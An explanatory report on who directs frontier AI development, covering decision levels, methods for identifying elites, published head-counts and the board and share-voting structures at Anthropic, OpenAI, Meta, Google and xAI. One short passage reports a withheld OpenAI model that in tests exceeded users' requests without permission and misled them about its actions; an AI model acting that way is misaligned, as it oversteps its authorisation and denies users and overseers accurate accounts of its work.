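# How many people direct frontier AI development, and who they are

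## What does it mean to direct frontier AI development?

Frontier AI development means building the most capable general-purpose AI models of a given time. Five American-owned companies do most of it: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which makes Gemini; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and xAI, Elon Musk's company. Three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, are some months behind. Directing this work means having decision authority over it, which is the recognised power to start, change, stop or approve something. People who only give advice do not have this authority, however often their advice is followed. The number of people who direct frontier AI therefore depends on which decisions are counted and how close to those decisions a person must be.

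A training run produces a frontier model. For weeks or months, many thousands of chips process huge amounts of text and other data and adjust the billions of numbers, called weights, that make up the model. The large first stage is pretraining, and a company manages only a few such runs a year, according to the Interconnects analysis *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*. Post-training then teaches the model how to answer, what to refuse and how to work through a problem, and engineers can improve this stage almost continuously.

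OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, took about 2 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, and GPT-4, from 2023, took about 10,000 times as many. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says another increase of that size is possible by 2030, in a data centre drawing five gigawatts. Lawyers and regulators like to use computing power to define frontier models because it roughly tracks ability and a company can estimate it before training starts, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) explains. But any fixed threshold soon becomes outdated when the computing power used to train the largest models grows ten-thousandfold in four years. Defining frontier models as the "most capable at the time" is vaguer, but the definition stays useful for longer.

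Deployment means making a model available for use, first inside the company, then often to selected customers, then to the public. Each stage can have its own rules. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and set a 14-day wait before its own researchers may use a newly trained model to work on future ones. Somebody had to make each decision, and an outsider who counted only public releases would miss the one about internal use.

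### From buying chips to withdrawing a model

Six large decisions shape a model, in roughly this order: buying computing power, dividing it among projects, starting the training run, setting the model's behaviour, releasing or withholding the model, and withdrawing it.

Decisions about buying computing power come first, and they constrain everyone who makes decisions later. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Its draft share prospectus, which Reuters saw and Inc. Russia summarised, listed commitments of at least $518 billion over about ten years. Anthropic must pay about 80 per cent of that whether or not it uses the machines, so a head of research who arrives in 2028 will have to work within those contracts.

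Then someone has to share the machines out. Researchers without computing power cannot find out which of their ideas work, as Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out. Tadepalli uses a simple model in which

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

On that formula, a laboratory that keeps all its researchers but halves their computing power loses about 27 per cent of its progress. The exponents are rough guesses, but it is hard to dispute that less computing power means slower progress. A company can therefore slow down without hiring or firing anyone. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an invented example in which a company slows down by cutting the share of its computing power devoted to making models more capable from 66 per cent to 20 per cent, with 51 per cent going to customers.

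A company decides to start a training run based on a forecast. It can estimate how long training will last, how much computing power and data it will use, and how capable the model should be. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) treats these estimates as material for a risk assessment. A company can also postpone a run, as Anthropic did when it moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits human intentions). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported.

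A model's behaviour depends partly on written rules, which developers try to instil through post-training. In September 2026 Microsoft AI published a draft code that forbids its models from ever resisting correction or shutdown. Anthropic has a similar rule. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, approve of the rule but add that it leaves open which people control the shutdown switch and which people decide to use it.

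Releasing a model is the decision the public sees. Developers withhold models less often, but OpenAI did so in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In tests, it had gone beyond what users asked for, sometimes without permission, and had misled them about what it had done, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*.

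A company can withdraw a model by switching it off if the model runs only on the company's own machines. If the company has published the weights, as the three Chinese companies often do, other people hold copies that no one can recall, so the decision to release the model is in effect permanent.

This sequence is coarse. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. A chief executive may never hear of most of these. Whoever makes them has some power over the model, so a single line between "directs" and "does not direct" is too simple.

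### Four levels of power

Shareholders, trustees or directors hold the final vote, which is the power to choose or remove the people who run the company. Some of them may know little about how a model works. At the next level down are approvers, whose agreement the company needs before it trains or releases a model. Technical leads each head a major part of development, such as pretraining, data or safety testing, and make its technical decisions. Below them, researchers and engineers do the ordinary work of running experiments, cleaning data and fixing what breaks.

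Suppose a company has 5,000 employees. A majority of its seven directors can dismiss the chief executive. Five directors come from outside the company, and the other two are the chief executive and the chief scientist. Nine executives, including those two, must agree to a training run or a release. The company has sixty technical leads, four of whom are also among the nine executives. Another 1,930 people work on the model.

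| Level | People at this level | Running total, each person counted once |
|---|---|---|
| Final vote | 7 | 7 |
| Approval | 9 | 14 |
| Technical leadership | 60 | 70 |
| Ordinary work on the model | 1,930 | 2,000 |

About 3,000 more employees work in sales, accounting, customer support and similar roles. "How many people direct this company's AI?" can therefore be correctly answered with 7, 14, 70, 2,000 or 5,000, depending on who counts as directing it. The proportions are made up, but the narrow top half of the table has some support in practice. Interconnects reports that core modelling teams stay small as companies grow, because a few people make the final architecture and data decisions, and hiring more people doesn't relieve that bottleneck.

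Even these small counts can overstate how many people must agree to a decision. Four of the seven directors are enough for a majority. If the chief executive may overrule the other eight executives, their agreement is not needed, and strictly speaking the company has one approver and eight advisers. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw a comparison with a rocket launch, where the controller polls every station and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. An organisation chart may not show whether nine people can each block a decision or merely attend the meeting where it is made.

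The table doesn't capture the pressure employees can put on their leaders. *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist's essay for Brookings, argues that the builders hold more power than their bosses because they are so hard to replace. But it concedes that perhaps no employee can stop a release alone, and that the leaders control the budgets. I take that to be the difference between influence and authority, and the levels above sort people only by authority.

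### Three ways of finding the powerful

Since the 1950s, social scientists have argued over how to identify the people who hold power in a city or a country. They settled on three main methods. The sociologist Domhoff's *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy* summarizes these as looking at who holds important positions, who has a reputation for power, and who gets their way when decisions are disputed.

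The positional method identifies an elite by the offices its members hold. A researcher picks the institutions that matter, lists their top posts and records who fills them. C. Wright Mills used this method in *The Power Elite* (1956), which placed American power in the upper reaches of business, the military and the executive branch. Thomas Dye used it repeatedly between 1976 and 2014, with several thousand office-holders each time. The method's weakness is that it doesn't determine where the elite ends, and the sample size usually depends on the researcher's money and staff, as Hoffmann-Lange (2018) observes in *Methods of Elite Identification*. A total of 5,000 people therefore reflects where the researcher chose to set the cut-off and isn't a finding about the elite's size.

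It is hard for outsiders to identify who directs development at a private AI company, because laboratories closely guard the structure of their training teams. Outsiders can see mostly the top titles, and they can't tell from a title alone whether its holder can block a release. A large shareholder may also have a decisive vote without holding any office.

Floyd Hunter's reputational method identifies the powerful by asking informed people who they are. Hunter used it in Atlanta in 1953 and then tried it on the whole United States. The national study began with nearly 500 names, and between 100 and 200 men repeatedly emerged as top leaders. Hoffmann-Lange is critical of Hunter's procedure and doubts that busy national figures went through lists of several hundred people. The method works better in a town, where influential people are few and know each other.

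A single AI laboratory is like a town in this respect, so the method might work well there if insiders would talk. Outsiders are more likely to name the chief executives they see on television. Reputation can also mislead about authority. Almost any panel of experts would have listed the researcher Noam Shazeer, whom Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back in 2024, but someone else decided how to divide Google's computing power. Less than two years later, Google cut the computing power of one of Shazeer's teams in favour of another project. Shazeer left for OpenAI shortly afterwards, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*.

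Robert Dahl distrusted both methods and studied actual decisions instead. For *Who Governs?* (1961), he traced decisions in four policy areas in New Haven, Connecticut, and recorded who had successfully proposed or vetoed something. This decisional method identified 50 top leaders and 1,063 sub-leaders. Only three of the 50 had prevailed in more than one area, which Dahl took as evidence that power in the city was spread out. Critics including Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that powerful people can keep a question from ever coming up, and that a study of decisions will then miss them.

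That objection applies more strongly to an AI company than to New Haven, which had public records, newspapers and officials willing to give interviews. An AI company announces a result and perhaps a reason. Jain's statement about GPT-6.1 Astra gave the reason, but not who objected or who could have overruled whom. If nobody dared to propose a training run, there would be no record of it at all.

The dispute over the methods has since eased. Domhoff reports that later studies of Atlanta supported Hunter's findings, and that all three methods led to the same conclusion in Dallas. Domhoff sides with Hunter in the dispute, but Scott (2012) also treats the approaches as complementary. Companies are not much like cities or countries, however, and Domhoff admits that researchers know little about how corporate boards work because it is hard to get access to them. For AI companies, the sensible course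 is to start with offices and votes, correct the list wherever an actual decision has become known, and rely on reputation mainly for the technical leads, whose colleagues know who decides what.

### Which companies count

The count covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A company is included if it trains its own general-purpose models from scratch, pays for training at the largest current scale, and competes for the lead with the resulting models. Some of the five are further from the lead than others, and a stricter rule would drop one or two.

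In September 2026, these five companies and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on safety standards for powerful AI, with Google signing for its laboratory. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign. Nvidia is left out of the count because its main part in the business is selling chips. A signature is weak evidence of technical standing, but the accord is an outside check on the list because the government and the companies arrived at nearly the same group for their own purposes.

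The main totals exclude DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which are included only as a comparison. Amodei estimates that American companies' models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. But the Chinese companies work under a different government and different company law, so adding their people to the American figures would make any pattern in who holds authority harder to see.

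Other writers count different companies. Rosenbacke and colleagues start with the four laboratories whose leaders answered a call to slow down, which leaves out Meta, and then add Microsoft. The Brookings essay includes Microsoft, the French company Mistral and the software firm Databricks. The choice makes a fairly small difference to the number of people at the top. If every company looked like the invented one, five of them would have 70 people with a final vote or a power of approval, or 350 including technical leads. Adding Microsoft would raise those figures to 84 and 420, and adding Mistral as well would raise them to 98 and 490.

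If the count covers whole workforces, including Microsoft would swamp the total. It employs far more people than OpenAI or Anthropic, and most of them work on products that have nothing to do with training a model. Adding Mistral would hardly change the total, but it would put a Paris-based company on a list of mostly Californian ones.

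## What numbers have been put forward?

### Five men

The smallest figure in circulation is five, from The Economist's *Five men control world-changing AI* (2026), published in April. The five are Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Within days, a column in the Colombian newspaper El Heraldo repeated the names and the magazine's cover question of whether the future of AI can be left to five people.

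A longer article, The Economist's *Could AI’s leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?*, compares the five with earlier tycoons. Its journalists picked the five people who had done most to control, distribute and popularise each of 11 waves of technology in America over the past 150 years, from railways to the internet. They scored each person on personal wealth, on the revenue, employment and market value of their company at its peak, and on how firmly they controlled it. The control score was the journalists' own judgement. They scaled the measures to the economy or the population of the day to compare a railway baron with a software founder. Records for many of the older tycoons were poor, and the magazine calls the result only its best estimate.

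Henry Ford ranked first. John D. Rockefeller was richer, with a fortune equal to about 1.5 per cent of American GDP, but Ford's company employed about 0.15 per cent of the American population in 1925. His family had owned all of it since buying out the minority shareholders in 1919. Jeff Bezos of Amazon ranked fourth, Musk eighth and Zuckerberg 11th. Musk owes his place mostly to cars and rockets, and Zuckerberg to social media. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, whose power depends more directly on AI, all ranked in the bottom half.

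One reason is that their laboratories have few workers, because building a model takes a small number of skilled people and a lot of computing power. A company that employed the same share of the population as Ford did in 1925 would have about half a million American workers today. OpenAI had roughly 4,000 employees in January 2026, according to The Information, a technology news site. The other reason is that none of the three controls his company as Ford did. OpenAI's board can dismiss Altman, and briefly did so in November 2023. Amodei owns only a small stake in Anthropic, and Hassabis had superiors at Google. The Economist adds that it is still early. Ten years after its founding, Ford's company was making about $1 billion a year in today's money, while OpenAI at the same age had yet to make a profit.

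The ranking measures the size of a business empire, not authority over AI. A small workforce lowers Altman's score but hardly weakens his say over what OpenAI trains. The points about control matter more here, and they are hard to reconcile with the claim that five men control AI, because a man doesn't control the technology alone if a board can dismiss him.

The Economist named five people for every wave of technology, regardless of how many had mattered, so its figure of five is not a count either. For AI, it named one man for each leading American company. The list leaves out all directors, trustees and technical leads, and all other executives who might be able to block a release.

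### Who heads Google DeepMind now?

The list of names was out of date in less than four months. On 5 August 2026 Hassabis told DeepMind's staff that he was handing over day-to-day operations to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had been the laboratory's chief technology officer. The message appears in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

Kavukcuoglu now heads Google DeepMind. He is a senior vice-president and reports to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). In a statement quoted in Daily Sabah's *DeepMind to be led by Turk as Google shakes up AI division*, Pichai made him responsible for all aspects of model development, DeepMind's research, and the teams behind the Gemini app. News reports from November 2026 that call Kavukcuoglu DeepMind's chief are right about the job, though he doesn't have Hassabis's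 old title of chief executive.

Hassabis now chairs the unit and is chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist* reports that he also advises DeepMind's teams and works with Pichai on strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Unless the chair can block a model, Hassabis now advises on models instead of approving them.

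Hassabis's place on the list was already open to question in April. Pichai had named Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect in an earlier reshuffle. Reuters reported that Kavukcuoglu answered directly to Pichai in that role, and to Hassabis only as DeepMind's technology chief. Nolan (2026), writing in Fortune, describes the August announcement as formalising Hassabis's shift away from daily management. People disagree about why he stepped back, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, but the reason doesn't change who has the job.

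Swapping one name for another leaves the total at five. A bigger problem is that The Economist mixed two kinds of office, naming the chief executive of the whole company for Meta but the head of the AI unit for Google. Listing only company chief executives would give Altman, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg and Pichai. Listing only laboratory heads would give six people, with Kavukcuoglu replacing Pichai, and Alexandr Wang and Nat Friedman replacing Zuckerberg. Wang and Friedman were leading Meta Superintelligence Labs together in January 2026, according to The Information. The two lists together contain eight names, or nine with Hassabis as chair, and include nobody below the head of a laboratory.

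### Organisation charts

The next larger figures come from The Information, whose reporters chart who holds which job at a technology company and who reports to whom. These charts apply the positional method to one company at a time. The site has charted all five American companies, but on different dates and with different boundaries.

| Chart | People shown | Who they are, in The Information's words | Last update |
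|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 24 | people "running" the unit | September 2025 |
| OpenAI | more than 30 | "people with power" | January 2026 |
| SpaceX and xAI | more than 50 | "executives" | February 2026 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | more than 60 | "top leaders and AI researchers" | January 2026 |
| Anthropic | 64 | "people with power" | May 2026 |

The charts cover about 0.4 per cent of staff at Google DeepMind, just under 1 per cent at OpenAI and about 2 per cent at Anthropic. Part of the fivefold gap between Google DeepMind and Anthropic comes from whom The Information counted, so it doesn't show that Anthropic spreads power five times as widely. The Anthropic chart includes the company's board and the members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the directors. Ten of those people hold no management post, and without them the chart would have 54 names.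 Much of the remaining gap may reflect how far down the hierarchy the reporters went.

The Information's editors have changed how many people they include before. Until March 2025, the site's chart of Google showed nine people in Hassabis's organisation. Then the site gave DeepMind its own chart and added more than a dozen names. The unit had been growing as Google moved the Gemini chatbot and other teams into it, but the count more than doubled in a day because the editors had decided to show more of the unit. By September, the site was showing 24 people. It once listed 200 people "in charge" of Google as a whole, nearly 100 of whom had not been on the previous chart.

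It is also hard to decide whom to count at the other companies. After xAI merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, The Information put both on one chart, and many of the people on it have little to do with AI. The head of the Starship rocket, for example, has a team of 14 engineering and production executives, according to *SpaceX* (Peterson, 2026). At Meta, Zuckerberg set up a separate group, Meta Compute, to manage the company's computing capacity, and its two heads report directly to him, The Information noted in January 2026. A count confined to Meta Superintelligence Labs can therefore miss the people who run the machines that every training run depends on. The site's chart of the whole company includes them among its 167 senior leaders, but it also includes many people who have no part in building models.

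Even a complete chart would show only who reports to whom. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, reports to Altman and spends most of his time writing code. The Information calls him a key player but warns that he is not immediately at the top of its chart. At Meta, nearly 30 people report directly to Wang, and they are very unlikely to all have an equal say over the next model.

The charts also go out of date quickly. DeepMind's is from September 2025, before Hassabis handed over. Both leaders of the Gemini team have since left Google. Shazeer went to OpenAI in June 2026, and Oriol Vinyals left in August to start a company with Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, and two other long-serving engineers. According to The Information, OpenAI reorganised its computing effort into three groups and appointed new leaders for it in March 2026, two months after its chart was last updated.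 Musk's list of direct reports at xAI is often in flux, according to *xAI* (Wayt, 2025).

Despite those faults, the charts are worth adding up. Together they show at least 228 people, or 178 without SpaceX and xAI. These are the only published figures above five that are based on named individuals, so other people can check and correct them. A couple of hundred is a reasonable estimate of how many people hold the top two or three levels of power in American frontier AI. The true number could easily be half or twice that, because a slightly different cut-off at each company would change it a lot.

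### "A few hundred people"

Many writers give a similar number without any charts. The claim goes back at least to April 2024, when Fortune (2024) reported a remark by Naveen Rao, then head of generative AI at the software company Databricks. Rao had told the Wall Street Journal that perhaps only a couple of hundred people in the world had the high-level skills that AI companies were looking for. He was talking about a labour shortage that had led companies to offer these people millions of dollars, and he didn't suggest that they ran anything.

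Rao's estimate of 200 was one person's guess, though he had reason to know the market because he helped to recruit for Databricks. In December 2024 an interviewer asked him whether fewer than 1,000 researchers could build a new frontier model, and he replied, "Yeah" (The Verge, *The AI talent wars are just getting started*, 2024). That answer is consistent with his estimate of 200, but the figure of 1,000 came from the interviewer and is five times as large.

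In the same interview, Rao said that making a model larger takes infrastructure engineers, whom he did not class as AI talent. His pool of people who can build a frontier model therefore excludes some of the people needed to build one. He also said that a single researcher's ideas can completely change a product. That may well be true, but someone else can still cut that researcher's computing power, as Shazeer's time at Google showed.

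Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known figure in June 2024. He wrote in *Situational Awareness* that perhaps a few hundred people, mostly in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, could see what was coming (Aschenbrenner, 2024). The figure refers to people who understood how soon AGI might arrive, which did not require authority at any laboratory. Aschenbrenner included himself, as Fortune (2025) pointed out, although he had already left OpenAI. A board member who could vote to remove a chief executive but thought AGI was decades away would not have been counted.

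The essay does say that these people are building the technology, which may be why readers took the figure for a count of those in charge. But when Aschenbrenner discusses who is in command, he writes about chief executives. He argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, should not be under the sole command of "a random CEO", and he wants the American government to take charge of developing it. In that part of the essay he uses "few hundred" again, this time to forecast the size of the core research team that would move to a secure site under this hypothetical government project. He gives no list or calculation for either number.

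Reuters asked eight sources how many elite researchers companies were competing to hire, and their answers ranged from a few dozen to around a thousand. This is the nearest thing to a reputational study, and the highest answer is about 20 or 30 times the lowest. Hunter's informants chose from lists of names, so he could see where they agreed. Reuters's sources each gave a total, so they may have had different researchers in mind, or different ideas of what makes a researcher elite.

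Repetition has made the figure seem more established. In May 2026, Mealha (2026) wrote in *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes*, for Euronews, that perhaps only a few hundred people could build frontier AI systems at scale, which is still a claim about skill. The Blaze's *Just hundreds of people control Earth's future. What do they want?* goes much further and makes a claim about control. In it, the engineer and essayist Stephen Pimentel quotes Rao's figure of a couple of hundred experts, argues that progress depends on their insight, and concludes that a very small number of people determine where AI goes. His evidence, however, is about who can train a model.

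One of Pimentel's own examples shows the gap between skill and authority. Of the 14 researchers who wrote the paper on LLaMA, an early Meta language model, 11 had left the company by 2025, and two of those helped found Mistral. They kept their skill when they left, but whatever authority they had over Meta's models stayed with Zuckerberg and whoever he hired next.

The 228 people on The Information's charts and the "few hundred" experts in Rao's pool are different groups, so the first figure doesn't confirm the second. The charts include SpaceX's finance chief, who presumably can't train a model. Rao's pool would include a gifted engineer who manages nobody and appears on no chart. Some people, such as the heads of pretraining, belong to both groups, but no one has published a list of Rao's experts, so the size of the overlap is unknown.

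### The estimates side by side

The largest numbers come from counting whole workforces. The Information's staff totals for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind add up to about 12,600, though they date from different months. The table lists this total beside the smaller figures.

| Figure | Level of power | Method | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (The Economist) | Heads of companies or laboratories: approval, and in some cases the final vote | Positional, with the number fixed in advance | Mixes company heads with a laboratory head; one name out of date within four months |
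| 24 to 64 per company, at least 228 in all (The Information) | Approval and technical leadership, with some holders of the final vote | Positional | Cut-off varies by company; includes rocket executives; goes out of date quickly |
| A couple of hundred (Rao, April 2024) | None: counts skill | One recruiter's guess | No names; says nothing about authority |
| A few hundred (Aschenbrenner) | None: counts foresight | Personal impression | No names; includes people outside the laboratories |
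| A few dozen to about 1,000 (Reuters) | None: counts outstanding researchers | Reputational, from eight sources | Sources disagree by a factor of 20 or more |
| Under 1,000 (Rao, December 2024) | None: counts skill | Agreement with an interviewer's figure | A ceiling, with no estimate beneath it |
| About 12,600 (staff of three companies) | Every level, and many people with no authority | Headcount | Most of those counted approve nothing; omits Meta and xAI |

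## Who holds the final vote at each company?

The final vote is the easiest of the four levels to count, because company law requires somebody to hold it. Shareholders normally elect a board of directors, and the board hires and dismisses the chief executive. Companies listed on a stock exchange must publish who has the votes. Of the five American developers, only OpenAI is still private. Meta and Anthropic are listed, Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and xAI belongs to SpaceX, both of which are also listed.

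None of the five companies simply gives each share one vote. Some give their founders extra votes, and OpenAI and Anthropic each give a body with a public mission the power to choose directors. Two numbers are therefore useful for each company. The first is the size of the smallest group that can choose who runs the company if its members agree. The second is the number of people with a seat in any body that votes on that choice. For the invented company with seven directors, the numbers are four and seven. They would be one and seven if one director held most of the votes and could replace the other six.

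### Anthropic's seven founders

Anthropic has the most complicated arrangement, and part of it is only a few months old. Seven people founded the company in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, and all seven still work there. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives their present jobs:

- Dario Amodei, chief executive
- Daniela Amodei, his sister, president and chair of the board
- Tom Brown, chief compute officer
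- Jack Clark, head of the Anthropic Institute
- Jared Kaplan, chief science officer
- Sam McCandlish, chief architect
- Christopher Olah, head of interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a model

The founders make up Founder LLC, a separate company that owns a single Class F share in Anthropic. That share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and all the Class A shares that the public can buy carry the other 49.9 per cent, according to Financial Express. The founders' percentage stays the same however many new shares Anthropic sells.

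Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and the majority decides how to use the share. Any four of the seven founders can therefore outvote every other shareholder, as Protos points out. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, has no part in Founder LLC, although people often call him a co-founder, according to the prospectus.

The founders also own ordinary shares, which give each of them about 1.6 per cent of the total vote. If all seven agree, they have about 61 per cent. If they split four to three, the majority has 50.1 per cent plus about 6.4 per cent of its own, and the other three have about 4.8 per cent. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, contrasts the way these seven colleagues share power with Elon Musk's position at SpaceX. Dario Amodei has one vote in seven, and he and his sister need two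 more to win.

The founders might also fail to reach a majority, for example if one abstained or left and the other six split evenly. In that case, Founder LLC must divide its vote in the same proportions as everyone else's, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Ordinary shareholders would then decide, and the founders hold about 22 per cent of the ordinary shares.

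The founders' control has no expiry date. A founder leaves Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. The special voting power begins to lapse only when two or fewer founders or their successors remain. The Legal 500 compared seven drafts of the prospectus and found no founder share in the first, when the Long-Term Benefit Trust held control.

### The trust and the board

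Anthropic set up the trust to balance the interests of the public against those of shareholders. It is meant to have five members with no financial interest in the company. Quartz (2026) named four in July 2026: Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs it; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, an expert on international affairs; and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, who had just joined. Cuéllar appears to have left since, which would leave three. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect new trustees themselves, so shareholders have no say in who joins.

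The trust also owns a single share, called Class T, which elects four of Anthropic's seven directors but carries no vote on general matters, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported on the day of the listing. The founders' share and the ordinary shares together elect the other three directors, so in practice the founders choose them.

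*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists six of the seven board seats as filled on 7 October 2026. Dario and Daniela Amodei held two. The trust had chosen Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and its fourth seat was empty. Investors with preferred shares had chosen Yasmin Razavi for the remaining seat. The listing put that seat under the founders' control, and the draft prospectus Reuters saw in September did not yet name anyone for it.

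### What happens if the founders and the trust disagree?

If the trustees wanted to replace Dario Amodei and the founders wanted to keep him, the trustees would have to work through the board. They can't dismiss him themselves, an Anthropic spokesperson said in 2023 in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reads the 2026 prospectus the same way. They can ask their four directors to vote for a dismissal and replace any who refuse with others who are willing. The founders' 50.1 per cent doesn't apply to those four seats. If all four directors agreed with the trustees, the board would dismiss Amodei by four votes to three.

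In October 2026 the trust could not have done this. It had the right to choose most of the board, but one of its four seats was empty. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and under the charter then in force the chief executive broke ties. Filling the vacancy may not be simple. The newsletter writer thezvi, who read the prospectus closely, warns that one of the trust's four seats is "trickier" than the rest.

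The founders' best reply would be to overrule or abolish the trust. Fortune (2026) reported in June, before the founders' share was public, that a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust. But loops found nothing in the October charter that lets other shareholders override the trustees, and concluded that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. According to thezvi's reading of the later prospectus, the founders can overrule the trust if they act together with employees. Anthropic is giving staff Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few matters.

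If that reading is right, the trust could win at first, but the founders would probably win a long fight if the staff sided with them. Founder LLC would continue after Amodei's dismissal, with at least six founders still in it. His successor would face the same controlling shareholders at every annual meeting and would need the cooperation of six people who run much of the company's research and computing.

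Anthropic's founders have less power to remove a chief executive whom the trust supports. A 50.1 per cent vote would normally be enough to replace a whole board, but the founders can elect only three of the seven directors, who would lose four to three.

Anthropic's smallest deciding group is therefore four people. Four directors can dismiss the chief executive, and four founders can settle anything that goes to a general shareholder vote. The full group is 14 people: seven founders, three trustees, and four directors who are not founders, including whoever holds Razavi's former seat. It excludes Amazon and Google because they hold their stock in Class N shares, which carry no general vote. Together they own 28.4 per cent of Anthropic's stock, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*.

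### OpenAI's two boards

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, its business arm, and can remove them. The Foundation's directors choose their own colleagues and successors without an outside vote, much as Anthropic's trustees do.

The Foundation's board and the company's board have nearly the same members. At the end of 2025 the Foundation had eight directors: Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards; Sam Altman; Adam D'Angelo; Sue Desmond-Hellmann; Zico Kolter; Paul Nakasone; Adebayo Ogunlesi; and Nicole Seligman. All except Kolter, who heads the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, also sat on the company's board. In July 2026 David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the custody bank BNY, joined both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*).

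If nobody else has joined or left, the Foundation has ten directors, and nine of them make up the company's entire board. Adding the two boards together would count 19 people with a final vote instead of ten.

Five of the company's nine directors can dismiss Altman. The other four could try to reverse the decision through the Foundation, but even with Kolter they would have only five of ten votes, one short of a majority. The Foundation is unlikely to act as a separate check on the company, since nine of its ten directors would be judging a decision they had just taken part in.

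OpenAI might list its shares in 2027, and the rules could change before then. The current rules rest partly on an agreement it made with state attorneys general in October 2025. A critic quoted by Fortune expects OpenAI to ask for changes if its structure makes the shares hard to sell at a good price.

### Companies with controlling shareholders

Mark Zuckerberg alone holds the final vote at Meta. He has about 61 per cent of the votes, mostly through Class B shares, which carry more votes than ordinary shares, according to Mint's *Meta suspends plan to issue new shares to Mark Zuckerberg*. He can elect the whole board without anyone else's support. If the directors dismissed him as chief executive, he could replace them and take the job back.

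Meta planned to give every shareholder new nonvoting Class C shares, which would have let Zuckerberg sell up to half of his stake over time and keep control. Investors sued. CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit* reported that the company has agreed not to issue the shares during the case and that the trial is due to start on 19 April 2027. The suit doesn't threaten Zuckerberg's current voting majority, but if the investors win, he will have to choose between keeping his votes and selling large numbers of shares.

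Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold the final vote when they vote together. They left their management posts in 2019 but kept Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. According to Alphabet's annual reports in recent years, the two together hold a little over half of the votes. Each has roughly a quarter, so neither can decide alone. Both also sit on the board, which can dismiss Sundar Pichai, the superior of Koray Kavukcuoglu at Google DeepMind. Page and Brin are therefore two steps removed from the laboratory and appear on none of the lists of people who lead it.

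SpaceX has owned xAI since the two merged in February 2026, so it controls who leads xAI. SpaceX has two classes of shares that give Musk "significant voting power", according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*, a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. He held nearly 80 per cent of the votes according to filings from before the merger. The merger and the stock market listing in June will have changed that figure, but The Straits Times says the listing concentrated power in his hands. This report therefore counts Musk as one person who holds a final vote.

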